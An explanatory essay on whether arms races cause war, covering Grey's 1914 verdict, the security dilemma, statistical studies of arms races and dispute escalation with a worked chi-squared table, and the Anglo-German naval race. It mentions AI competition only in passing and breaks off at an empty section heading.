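# Were arms races historically benign? The pre-1914 debate and what it implies for AI competition

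## What is the dispute about?

An arms race is a build-up in which two or more rivals increase their forces faster than usual, each in response to the other. Since the First World War, historians and political scientists have argued over whether such races cause wars. The best-known answer came from Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary when war broke out in 1914. In *Twenty-Five Years, 1892-1916*, Grey (1925) accepted that the war had several causes, but thought the truest statement was that "militarism and the armaments inseparable from it made war inevitable". He reasoned that governments had bought arms to make their people feel secure, but had produced fear everywhere instead. Revisionists argue that arms races have led to war less often than Grey's sentence implies. People now make both arguments about the competition to build advanced AI.

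History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* dates Grey's use of the word "inevitable" to 1914, but the statements in which he used it come from 1924 and 1925. His claim in 1914 was narrower. He told an audience in Manchester that February that excessive spending on arms "must lead to catastrophe", according to Century Ireland's *Arms expenditure ‘may bring catastrophe’*. He meant a catastrophe for European prosperity and civilization, and he expected governments to learn this from financial pressure.

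Ten years later, in a House of Lords debate printed in Hansard's *Limitation of Armaments*, Grey said that the state of feeling which armaments had created made the war "possible, if not inevitable". He also said in that speech that there would have been no European war in 1914 if Germany and Austria had been determined to avoid one. The two statements are consistent only if "inevitable" means that war would have come at some point, not that it had to come in August 1914. His memoir supports this reading. He wrote there that even if Prussian militarism bore all the guilt for 1914, one would still have to ask how much longer a continent of frightened, armed states could have kept the peace.

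Grey also had a record to defend. *The Long Shadow of War* (Otte, 2015) notes that his tenure remains contested and that his critics have the upper hand. One charge was that Britain should have introduced conscription and deterred Germany with a large army. Grey asked his readers to imagine a minister attempting this after 1905. The minister would have needed an expeditionary force of at least 500,000 men and estimates of at least £100 million a year, more than double what Parliament actually voted, and would have had to justify them every year by pointing to Germany. Grey argued that for the first six or seven years the new army would have been less fit for a serious war than the old volunteer one. He concluded that German leaders would have struck during that interval, so the policy would have hastened the war. The argument is serious, but it can't be tested, and it defends Grey's own decisions.

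### How later generations used 1914

The peacemakers of 1919 shared Grey's view and made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. In the 1924 House of Lords debate, Lord Parmoor, replying for the government, accepted in principle that the growth of armaments was the main cause of the war. He added that the outbreak of war in 1914 had disproved the old doctrine that a strong man armed keeps his house in peace.

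Grey told the Lords that states would go on arming until they felt secure, and would not feel secure while the others armed. He tentatively proposed a mutual pledge, which would have to start with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Belgium. If one signatory refused to take a dispute to the League, the rest would side against it with their full strength, and on the basis of that promise each would start to limit its arms. No such settlement held, and in 1933 an address to the Empire Club of Canada described a standing quarrel between an "Anglo-Saxon thesis", disarmament before security, and a "French thesis", security before disarmament. The French thesis already contained much of the later revisionist argument, since it treated armaments as a symptom of political insecurity. Eric Dorn Brose recounts in *1914-1918-online*, an encyclopedia of the war, that the League's attempt at arms reduction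 ran from 1926 to 1935 and failed.

Hitler's rearmament then seemed to reverse the lesson. On the conventional reading, the Second World War happened because Britain, France and the United States had armed too little. History News Network finds this as crude as Grey's formula. Britain and France began to respond in 1935–36, and by 1937 Europe was in a full arms race. Hitler had wanted unchallenged superiority, but by 1939 he had accepted that his rivals had greater resources and that his position would worsen with time, and he attacked Poland. On this account, Hitler went to war because he was losing the arms race and would not accept the result, which fits neither Grey's formula nor the conventional reading well.

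During the Cold War, opponents of nuclear weapons cited 1914 as proof that arms races end in disaster. Their critics replied that an arms race could strengthen deterrence by making war more terrible, and cited the 1930s as a warning against slowing down. The end of the Cold War did not settle the dispute, because hawks credited the arms race with exhausting the Soviet Union while others credited Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stop racing. Much of the writing about 1914 therefore supported one side or another in the policy debates of its time. Historians now consider the arms race a less important cause of the war than Grey did, though not a trivial one. Brose lists it among many causes but finds that it weighed heavily in the decisions to go to war in Germany, Britain and Turkey.

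### An older meaning of "revisionist"

The word "revisionist" also refers to a group of writers from the 1920s who made a different argument. Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles had made Germany accept responsibility, with its allies, for the damage caused by a war that their aggression had imposed. The German Foreign Office set up a section to attack this "war guilt" clause and paid for journals and lecture tours, particularly in the United States, according to a companion article in *1914-1918-online*. Some critics outside Germany, the revisionists of this earlier debate, blamed Paris and St Petersburg instead of Berlin. Mombauer (2015) writes in *Guilt or Responsibility?* that they were largely drowned out until, by the 1930s, a more conciliatory consensus blamed impersonal forces for the war. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer broke that consensus and turned attention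 back to the decision-makers in Berlin.

The revisionist argument about arms races concerns whether build-ups tend to cause wars at all. It is separate from the quarrel over war guilt, which was about which government was responsible for one war, and a person can accept either position without the other. The two can even conflict. Blaming armaments suited the consensus of the 1930s because every power had them, whereas a writer who thinks arms races seldom cause wars has to look for the cause in political conflicts and the choices of particular leaders.

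### The terms of the argument

Much of the theory starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950, arguing that states seek power to be safe and so make their neighbours seek more. In 1951 the British historian Herbert Butterfield focused on the psychology, arguing that each side knows its own intentions are peaceful and cannot see why the other doubts them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, traced the dilemma to international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and examined when it is severe and when it eases.

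Grey's memoir gives the example of a country that enlarges its army and builds strategic railways towards its neighbour's frontier. The neighbour does the same in reply. The first government calls this unreasonable, because its own measures were only precautions. The second answers that its measures were precautions too, and that the other side began. Neither wants a war, but a railway that can bring up defenders can also bring up an invasion force, so neither government can prove its good intentions by pointing to what it has built.

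Two models of arms races lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, build-ups feed mutual fear and so make war more likely. In the deterrence model, build-ups keep the peace by making attack unprofitable, and weakness invites war. The choice between them depends largely on what the rival wants. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* presents the spiral as a process between states that seek only security and whose goals are compatible. If a government is bent on conquest, restraint would give it an opportunity rather than reassure it. This is why 1914 and the 1930s can be used to support opposite lessons, and why the debate about arms races keeps returning to German motives.

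A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Grey was describing the preventive motive when he wrote that "Germany became afraid that she would presently be afraid". A state with this motive anticipates a crossover point, when a rising rival overtakes it or seems about to. The motive persists because the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its greater power later, which is known as a commitment problem. A slow race that everyone understands gives states little reason for a pre-emptive attack, but it may still give them ample reason for a preventive war.

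The offence–defence balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to take territory or disarm a rival than to prevent either. Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Together, these two variables give his four cases.

### Europe before 1914

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance between 1879 and 1882. France and Russia allied in 1894. Britain stood outside both blocs until it settled its colonial differences with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These settlements created the Triple Entente, which aligned the three countries without a formal alliance among all of them. In 1904 the two continental blocs were already competing in arms, but Brose judges that the competition did not necessarily threaten war at that point. The Franco-Russian side had 39 battleships to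 the Triple Alliance's 34, the two sides' armies were roughly matched, and no war scare had involved both alliances since the 1880s.

Then came a run of crises:

- **Morocco, 1905–06.** Germany challenged France's position in Morocco, hoping to separate it from Britain. The British and French army staffs began joint planning instead.
- **Bosnia, 1908–09.** Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina. Russia, still weak after its defeat by Japan, gave way under German pressure, and its leaders resolved not to do so again.
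- **Morocco, 1911.** A German gunboat anchored in a Moroccan port, and the war scare lasted from July until October.
- **The Balkans, 1912–13.** Serbia, Montenegro, Greece and Bulgaria attacked Turkey, and Bulgaria then fought its former allies. The great powers stayed out, but their armies redoubled their preparations.

On 28 June 1914 Bosnian Serb terrorists killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and by 4 August all the great powers except Italy were at war.

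There were two arms races in these years. The naval race, chiefly between Britain and Germany, intensified in 1906 when Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. By Brose's figures, Britain had 34 of the new battleships and battle cruisers in 1914–15, and Germany had 22. The land race, which set Germany and Austria-Hungary against France and Russia, came late. Germany's peacetime army grew from about 607,000 men in 1904 to only 646,000 in 1912, then jumped to 811,000 in 1914. The French army grew from 612,000 to 850,000 between 1912 and 1914, and in June 1914 Russia adopted a programme to expand its army to 1,885,000 by 1917.

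German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 percent after 1911 because Germany shifted money to the army. The naval and army races differed in their rivals, weapons and timing, so conclusions about the dreadnoughts don't necessarily apply to the armies.

### Three meanings of "benign"

Someone who calls these races benign may mean that they did not cause war, that they stayed gradual and predictable, or that they did little harm. Each claim can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

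Researchers test the claim about war in two ways. The first is to compare, across many pairs of rivals, how often militarized disputes (confrontations in which states threaten, display or use force) grew into war with and without an arms race under way. The comparison is essential because a list of races that ended in war does not show how dangerous racing is. But governments also arm because they expect war, so races and wars would go together even if the weapons influenced nobody's decisions. The second way is to read what leaders wrote and said as they decided, to see whether the military balance influenced them. This can show that armaments affected when a government chose to fight, or who joined in, without showing that they created the quarrel.

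Building times, published budgets and the accuracy of each side's forecasts help show whether a race was gradual and predictable. Warships and conscript armies took years to prepare, and parliaments debated the cost in public. But Brose describes a "quiet" race in machine guns, artillery and aircraft. Deputies and journalists, who counted battleships and divisions, largely missed it. Between 1904 and 1911 the number of men in the German army grew by less than 1 percent, while spending on the army rose by 28 percent. Even experts could not be sure how the new weapons would perform in battle.

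A predictable arms race can still be dangerous. German generals could see roughly when Russia would complete its military programme, and the date itself alarmed them.

Harm is the broadest of the three. It includes the financial cost, such as the rise in German army spending from £36.6 million in 1904 to £78.3 million in 1913. It also includes damage to diplomacy. Grey complained that the growth of the German fleet undercut those in Britain who wanted friendlier relations. A race can do both kinds of harm without leading to war, and those who say that the arms race broke the Soviet Union are themselves describing a heavy cost in peacetime. The harm is harder to measure than the spending, because one has to estimate what the rivals would have spent and agreed to without the race. If war does come, whatever its cause, the weapons already built also affect how many people it kills.

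## How often have arms races been followed by war?

Lewis Fry Richardson, the British mathematician whose equations became the standard starting point for modelling arms races, found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929. He suspected that they had missed some, because they seldom studied spending figures. Even a complete count of wars preceded by arms races would leave out the races that ended peacefully, so it could not show how often arms races ended in war.

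In 1958, Samuel Huntington listed some arms races that were followed by war and others that were not. The statistical debate began with Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which studied 99 serious disputes between major powers to see which became all-out wars. For each power, Wallace fitted a curve to its arms spending to smooth out yearly jumps, then took the rate of growth before the dispute. He multiplied the two powers' rates, and a high product was meant to identify pairs in which both sides had been arming fast at the same time.

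By this measure, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (82 percent), compared with only 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an early warning of war and might play a central part in causing it. He also discussed the implications for SALT II, the treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons then under debate.

Wallace looked only at pairs of states that already had a serious dispute, so his result does not mean that 82 percent of arms races end in war. Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, used the name "tinderbox hypothesis" for the idea Wallace tested, which is that an arms race need not start a dispute but makes a dispute more likely to turn into a war.

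### Why Wallace's figure shrank

Critics first objected to how Wallace counted wars. He split disputes with several participants into pairs of states and treated each pair as a separate case. When Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia, France and Britain in August 1914, he therefore had six wars that followed years of heavy spending, all from one crisis. The two world wars supplied most of the support for his result. He even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a separate case, although the Second World War had been going on for years.

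The index was also flawed because it multiplied two growth rates, which can give very different situations the same score. The product is 100 if both powers increase their spending by 10 percent a year, but also if one increases it by 50 percent and the other by 2 percent. The index could therefore count a one-sided build-up as a race. Wallace did not publish his scores, and other researchers could not reproduce them.

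Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the test with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He treated a dispute with several participants as one case and counted an arms race only where both sides' average growth in spending had passed a threshold. Of the 12 disputes that followed an arms race, 3 became wars (25 percent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 percent). (One circulating version of his table gives 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, but it transposes two cells and does not match his published percentages. The statistical test gives the same result with either version.) Diehl found no discernible relationship between arms races and escalation to war, even when he separated the centuries or allowed for one-sided build-ups.

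Mike Horn's 1984 conference paper also kept disputes whole but used a different index. According to Morrow, at most 9 of Horn's 15 six-year races (60 percent) and 6 of his 13 twelve-year races (46 percent) ended in war. These rates are well above Diehl's, although both men started from Wallace's material. With so few races, reclassifying three or four cases under a new definition can change the result substantially. Morrow concluded that disputes after an arms race escalated more often than others, but not overwhelmingly.

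Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined the rival definitions with the rival lists of disputes and found a positive and statistically significant link between arming and escalation in every combination. The results changed little when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars, so double counting had inflated Wallace's figure but did not account for the whole association. In one of her larger tests, she applied Diehl's own index to 257 disputes involving major states. War followed in 14 of the 53 disputes that came after an arms race, and in 17 of the 204 that did not.

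### One table worked by hand

Studies in this literature usually use the chi-squared test, which compares the observed numbers with those expected if arms races made no difference. Sample's 257 disputes illustrate how the test works.

| | After an arms race | No arms race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| No war | 39 | 187 | 226 |
| Total | 53 | 204 | 257 |

Overall, 31 of the 257 disputes (12 percent) became wars. If arms races were irrelevant, about 12 percent of the 53 disputes with an arms race (the first column) should have become wars, which is 31 × 53 / 257, or 6.4. The actual number was 14. The same calculation gives 24.6 expected wars without an arms race, 46.6 expected peaceful outcomes with one, and 179.4 without one.

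For each of the four cells, one subtracts the expected number (E) from the observed number (O), squares the difference and divides by the expected number. Chi-squared is the sum:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 9.05 + 2.35 + 1.24 + 0.32 ≈ 12.97

In a table of this size, chance alone would produce a chi-square value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 12.97 or higher about three times in ten thousand. Diehl's table gives 1.06, which chance would match or exceed about three times in ten.

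The test shows only whether a difference is likely to be due to chance. Comparing the two rates shows how large it is. In Sample's table, 26.4 percent of disputes after an arms race became wars, compared with 8.3 percent of other disputes, which makes war about 3.2 times as frequent after an arms race.

Diehl's finding then looks less like a contradiction of Sample's. At Sample's rate of 26 percent, about three of Diehl's 12 disputes would have ended in war, and three did. Twelve disputes were too few to distinguish a doubling of the risk from no effect.

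Newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals, meaning states whose leaders see each other as enemies, show a similar pattern. Of the 95 confrontations that began while a mutual build-up was already under way, 20 became wars, compared with 180 of the other 2,229. A war here means fighting between the two states that killed at least 1,000 people. The coding of build-ups is provisional, so the exact ratio may change.

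| Data | War rate after an arms race | War rate otherwise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 |
| Sample, with Diehl's index | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

The chi-squared test assumes that the cases are independent. But disputes between the same two countries often have a common history, and a war between coalitions counts several times in any data set made of pairs of countries. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the test implies, even where the direction of the result is consistent.

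### What a sample of disputes leaves out

A dispute is already a partial failure of deterrence, because at least one side has threatened or used force. Suppose two states arm against each other and both become so cautious that neither makes a threat for twenty years. The deterrence model predicts this outcome, but a sample made only of disputes leaves it out. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the rule for choosing cases affects the answer.

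The chance of war during an arms race depends on the chance that a dispute breaks out and the chance that the dispute then becomes a war. Wallace, Diehl and Sample measured the second. If arms races doubled the chance of escalation but halved the number of disputes, the overall risk of war would stay the same. If arms races also produced more disputes, studies of escalation alone would understate the danger.

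In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races without reference to disputes. They looked for periods between 1816 and 1993 when strategic rivals armed in response to each other, and only then checked what followed, so their sample could include races that deterred disputes. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. The association remained when they estimated the step into a dispute and the step into war separately, in case hostility between the two countries explained both the arming and the fighting.

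Their work is the best statistical evidence against the view that arms races generally keep the peace. But it does not support the idea that arms races cause most wars. Only 13 of the 79 interstate wars on the standard list for 1816 to 1992 came after an arms race. An arms race can still raise the risk of war, just as drinking makes a road accident more likely even if most accidents involve sober drivers.

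### Rivalry as a common cause

Governments also arm because they expect war, which could explain the whole association between arms races and war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, centred their reply to Sample on this point. They wanted researchers to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It is direct if the build-up itself leads a government to fight, indirect if, for example, the build-up creates fear that makes a later crisis harder to settle, and spurious if an older conflict explains both the arms and the war.

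A two-column table cannot distinguish these possibilities. Crescenzi and Diehl asked for tests that included several causes, followed pairs of states over longer periods, covered minor powers, and relied less on military spending to measure arming. Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, called their discussion generally well reasoned and repeated several of their points, but had some reservations about their plans for future research.

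Later studies tried to account for rivalry directly. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011), again using Diehl's definition of an arms race, found that between 1816 and 2000 arms races made war more likely in "locked-in" rivalries, those that had already produced many disputes. Their evidence suggests that arms races are a secondary cause of war, adding to the danger between states whose relations are already very bad. Sample (2012), however, found that mutual build-ups also raised the risk of escalation between states that were not rivals. If she is right, rivalry cannot fully explain the association between arms races and war.

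The link between arms races and war also depends on the period. In a study of Greece and Turkey that reviews this literature, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report that Sample found the link among major powers only before 1945. Adding minor powers left this contrast largely intact. Nuclear weapons are one possible explanation, but so much else changed after 1945 that the timing alone cannot establish it. The association is strongest in the earlier period, which is the relevant one for the debate about 1914. Applying the average to a later competition requires a reason to expect the older pattern to hold.

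Arms races are also hard to identify in statistical studies. Two countries may both raise their spending because of a new technology, or because each is worried about a third. Spending figures show that the increases coincided, but not whether each side was responding to the other. Many researchers therefore speak of "mutual military build-ups", a term that doesn't imply a motive. Researchers often use strategic rivalry as a substitute for evidence of motive, but Nioutsikos and colleagues object that it is too coarse. By one classification, Greece and the Ottoman Empire were rivals from 1827 to 1930, but relations between them varied a great deal in that time.

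Spending data would largely miss the naval race between Greece and the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government arranged to acquire two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered ships in response, but they would arrive later than the Ottoman ones. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the general Ioannis Metaxas then seriously explored a preventive war. The First World War broke out first, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. A data set would record at most a build-up that did not lead to war between the two countries, although the race had given Greece a reason to attack. At least one earlier data set includes no mutual build-up between them at any time.

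### Military spending and deterrence since 1948

The most ambitious recent test in favour of deterrence is *Military Spending and War*, a working paper by the economists Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) that had not been peer reviewed. It uses data on 161 countries over 75 years to test whether a country that raised its military spending was more or less likely to be in conflict up to twenty years later. The data cover 299 conflicts, defined as any armed conflict involving a state with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and the large majority are civil wars.

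Their basic equation is:

Conflict(i, t+h) = μ(i) + λ(t) + γ(h) · log Spending(i, t) + β · Conflict(i, t−1) + error

Here *i* is the country, *t* the year and *h* the number of years ahead. The term μ(i) removes permanent differences between countries, such as having a hostile neighbour, so the equation compares each country with itself at other times. The term λ(t) removes whatever affected all countries in the same year. The equation includes the previous year's conflict because a country at war last year is very likely to be at war this year. The number of interest is γ(h), the association between spending now and conflict *h* years later.

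Benmelech and Monteiro find no statistically significant short-run association between military spending and conflict. In the long run, they find that higher spending is associated with a slightly lower chance of conflict. A 12 percent rise in spending, about the average yearly change, goes with a fall of 0.6 percentage points from a base of 26 percent. A country that raised its spending by 12 percent a year for ten years would roughly triple it, and its chance of conflict would fall to about 24 percent, a relative decline of 8.3 percent.

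The argument for reading this as deterrence depends on the direction of the bias. Governments tend to spend more when they expect trouble, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. If the estimate is still zero or negative, the true effect is probably no higher. The two economists also calculate that unobserved factors would have to be 1.5 to 2 times as important as the observed ones to reduce the long-run estimate to zero, which they think unlikely. But this benchmark is only as good as the observed factors, which do not include what governments privately expected. The paper says that the long-run estimates "should not be interpreted as causal", yet its conclusion treats them as evidence that spending reduces conflict.

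The division by type of conflict matters more for the debate about arms races. The long-run decline comes entirely from conflicts between states and non-state groups such as rebels, and spending has no discernible effect on conflict between states. Benmelech and Monteiro also find no significant effect on direct conflict when they study pairs of countries. They find a reduction only when they add indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. This part of the study covers at most 61 conflicts and leaves out pairs that had no direct or indirect conflict in the period. They argue that spending can hardly matter between countries such as Nigeria and Chile, but the rule also removes any pair that armed heavily and was completely deterred. The effect is no longer significant when all pairs are included.

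The study also does not isolate arms races, because it adds the two countries' spending together, and the total rises in the same way whether both arm or only one does. It covers only the period after the Second World War, when the link Sample found between arms races and war among major powers had already disappeared. The results also vary by regime. The same 12 percent rise in spending is associated with a 3.6 percent fall in the likelihood of conflict for democracies and a 0.84 percent rise for autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro attribute this difference to intent, since democracies are less likely to arm for an attack. The finding is compatible with the spiral model being right about some governments and the deterrence model about others.

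In the study, higher military spending went with slightly fewer conflicts in the long run, but also with slightly deadlier ones. Annual battle deaths were about 1.8 percent higher when the participants in a conflict had spent 12 percent more on their forces.

### The risk in one dispute and the risk in a whole race

In the later studies, between a fifth and a quarter of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, about two to three times the rate for other disputes. These rates are for single disputes, and an arms race can last through several. If each dispute carried a one-in-four risk of war and the risks were independent, the chance of war over three disputes would be 58 percent.

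Real disputes are not independent, since leaders may learn caution from one crisis or decide never to back down again, but there is some evidence that counting each dispute separately makes arms races look safer than they were. Sample followed the same pairs of countries forward and found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without escalation were between states that went to war with each other within five years. The great powers did not fight one another in the crises over Morocco and the Balkans, so a count by dispute would record each crisis as a peaceful outcome.

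## Did the Anglo-German naval race help cause the war of 1914?

The naval race between Britain and Germany did little to start the war of 1914, but it helped bring Britain in, which made the war much larger. Averages over many disputes cannot show whether weapons influenced the decisions of 1914, but historians can follow this race, the most frequently cited case, ship by ship.

### Tirpitz's plan

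Germany set out to build a large battle fleet with its navy laws of 1898 and 1900. According to Bönker (2015), *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two capital ships (the largest and most heavily armed warships) for every three British ones. He thought a fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he expected Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power rather than risk such a war.

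According to *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann, 2016), if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of winning. Tirpitz believed that Britain could neither pay for that many nor find the crews for them.

He was wrong about British finances, and wrong to expect a contest in numbers alone. The Royal Navy kept making its ships bigger, faster and better armed, so Germany had to pay more for each ship as well as build more of them. His diplomatic assumptions failed too. According to Brose's survey in 1914-1918-online, German leaders thought that Britain and France would remain enemies, which would give Germany time to build its fleet and then press Britain into an alliance on German terms. Instead, Britain settled its differences with France in 1904. Later that year Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, began to bring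 battleships home from the Mediterranean and the Far East.

Tirpitz's plan only partly fits the security dilemma, in which one state mistakes another's defensive measures for a threat. Germany did fear a British attack, but its secret internal papers also state the aim of challenging British sea power, and Tirpitz meant to use the fleet to apply pressure in peacetime. British suspicion was therefore at least partly justified.

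### Dreadnoughts and the scare of 1909

The Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906 and commissioned it in December. The ship displaced nearly 18,000 tons, compared with about 12,000 for the newest battleships of 1904, and carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. Steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots rather than 18. Britain also built battle cruisers, which were similar in size but had less armour and could exceed 25 knots. *Dreadnought* outclassed all older battleships, including Britain's own, so the count of modern ships began again from a low number.

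Germany included the new types in its next two navy laws. The 1906 law provided for three large ships a year, and the 1908 law raised this to four a year for the next four years. In January 1907 Admiral Eduard von Capelle, one of Tirpitz's top advisers, had warned that with a faster programme Germany "would be tarred with the stigma of starting an arms race" (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, *Arms Races in International Politics*, 2016). In 1908 Lord Esher, a British courtier who lobbied for the armed forces, demanded two British ships for every German one.

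Both governments could follow the race in public documents. The navy laws set the German building rate years ahead, and each country's parliament approved the money. Battleships were easy to count and took years to build. Readers of the 1906 and 1908 laws could work out that Germany planned to start building 22 large ships between 1906 and 1911, three in each of the first two years and four in each of the next four. Brose counts 22 German dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in 1914–15. The exact match is partly chance, since lists differ over which ships to include, but the published laws were a good guide to the eventual size of the fleet.

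Published programmes were a poorer guide to timing than to numbers. A programme can give the right number of ships and the wrong dates if shipyards start work early, or order guns and armour ahead of schedule. In 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was building its capital ships faster than it admitted. Neither navy had many modern ships then, so a few early deliveries could have changed the balance. Britain had put seven dreadnoughts and battle cruisers into service by the end of that year, and Germany had five in 1910.

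The British government responded with a programme of eight new capital ships. It also introduced the "People's Budget", whose new taxes led to a constitutional crisis but suggested that Britain could raise whatever money it needed to stay ahead. In Bönker's account, the scare and the German law of 1908 brought the naval race into the open.

Germans also feared that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had destroyed the Danish fleet at Copenhagen during the Napoleonic Wars. Seligmann compares this "Copenhagen complex" with the British fear of a surprise invasion, which was the subject of many popular novels. Building more warships did not assure either country that the other would not strike first.

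Ship counts were also a poor measure of how well the ships could fight. According to Brose, the German navy led the British navy in gunnery by 1914 because it had better range finders, more experience of centralized fire control and better-trained crews.

Both navies turned ship launches and fleet reviews into public spectacles, which the historian Jan Rueger has called "naval theatre". Bönker argues that these displays fed hostility between the two countries, and continued to do so after Britain had won the race. The ceremonies made the ships easy to count, but they also turned them into a matter of national pride, which made it harder for politicians to give any up.

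### Why the talks failed

In 1908 David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the German ambassador that every Englishman would spend his last penny to preserve British naval supremacy. The two governments still tried several times to negotiate. In 1909 Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any war on the continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first, and refused to promise a neutrality that would let Germany defeat France and Russia.

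In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin while Germany was preparing another navy law. He came back without an agreement to reduce naval spending. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, concluded that only a promise of neutrality would satisfy Germany, and that Britain could not give one.

Bönker thinks the talks had no chance of success, because neither side would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage. Britain wanted to keep its clear naval superiority while limiting the cost. In Germany, successive chancellors and most civilian foreign-policy officials wanted an agreement, but Tirpitz blocked it.

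Winston Churchill, who had taken charge of the Admiralty in 1911, then proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start new capital ships. Bönker dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Whatever Churchill intended, a pause by both sides would have preserved Britain's lead, which Germany was building ships to reduce.

These talks partly support the revisionist argument, because the main obstacle was Britain's position in a future continental war, and an agreement on ships alone would not have removed it. But the race also harmed relations directly by giving Tirpitz the power to obstruct civilians who wanted a settlement with Britain.

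### How far behind was Germany?

Brose and Bönker agree on the number of German ships at the outbreak of war but not on the number of British ones.

| Date and measure | Britain | Germany | Germany as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904, battleships built or under construction | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| 1904, naval spending (£ million) | 36.8 | 10.7 | 29% |
| 1913, naval spending (£ million) | 48.8 | 23.8 | 49% |
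| 1913, shipbuilding alone (£ million) | 17.1 | 11.4 | 67% |
| 1914–15, dreadnoughts and battle cruisers | 34 | 22 | 65% |
| The same, with ships still to be completed (Brose) | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| The same, with ships still to be completed (Bönker) | 45 | 26 | 58% |

Britain stayed ahead throughout, but its lead did not grow by every measure. Germany's naval spending rose from less than a third of Britain's to about half. Germany had passed Tirpitz's ratio of two to three by Brose's figures, if unfinished ships are included, but was well short of it by Bönker's. The claim that Britain had "won" therefore rests on more than the number of modern ships.

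Money is part of the explanation. Britain could tax income and wealth nationally, whereas the German government relied on consumption taxes until 1913 and borrowed to pay for half of its new dreadnoughts. Germany also had to maintain a large army. Stevenson (2016) explains in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* that Germany decided in the winter of 1911–12 to put the army ahead of the navy. The second Moroccan crisis had just suggested to German leaders that the navy was an ineffective means of political pressure and that a stronger army might work better.

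British strategy further reduced the value of the German fleet. Tirpitz had designed it for battle in the North Sea, but from about 1905 the Admiralty was planning a long-distance blockade. If the British fleet stopped German trade while staying out of reach, Germany could have two-thirds as many battleships as Britain and still lose its access to the oceans.

### Was the race over before the war?

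Bönker writes that the arms race was "decided almost as soon as it started", though German naval leaders struggled to admit it. Stevenson, citing a chapter by Seligmann, says the naval race was losing impetus on the eve of the war. Diplomats had also learned to set the naval question aside and deal with other matters. The crisis of July 1914 began in the Balkans, not with a naval decision, and grew through decisions about alliances and armies.

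Relations between the two countries had not moved steadily towards war either. Rueger (2011), in *Revisiting the Anglo-German antagonism*, asks why two peoples with close dynastic, religious and economic ties, who had never fought each other, drifted apart and went to war. In his later book on Heligoland, quoted by the Naval Historical Foundation (2017), he says that the decades before the war brought "an increase in both cooperation and conflict", and he rejects the idea that a shift towards enmity was inevitable. If he is right, a history that lists only battleships and war scares will make the war look more likely than it was.

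Some naval historians, also known as revisionists, go further, but their argument is about British policy rather than whether arms races cause wars. They hold that the Admiralty worried mainly about France and Russia, whose armoured cruisers could attack British trade across the oceans. On this view, Fisher planned to defend Britain with torpedo craft and the oceans with battle cruisers, and the German battle fleet was a threat the Navy could confine to the North Sea. Seligmann (2011), in *The Anglo-German naval race*, summarizes their conclusion that the Admiralty deliberately exaggerated the German threat to gain political support and money.

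Seligmann rejects the revisionist account. British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century, and Japan destroyed much of the Russian navy in 1904–05. Britain's east coast was long, poorly defended and in places closer to German naval bases than to British ones. Above all, the Royal Navy's spending does not fit the revisionist account. By August 1914 it had ordered 32 of the latest battleships, and Seligmann says all were stationed facing Germany.

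The two sides are partly describing different years. Bönker finds that France and Russia shaped British naval policy until well after 1906, and that Germany had become a primary concern by 1908. This timing also matters for the common claim that the German fleet drove Britain to align with France and Russia. Britain reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, before the race peaked, and largely to protect its empire. Brose adds that both agreements were also meant to help the partners stand together against Germany. The naval race can better explain why these ties grew closer after 1908 than why they began.

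### Did Germany fear a worsening ratio?

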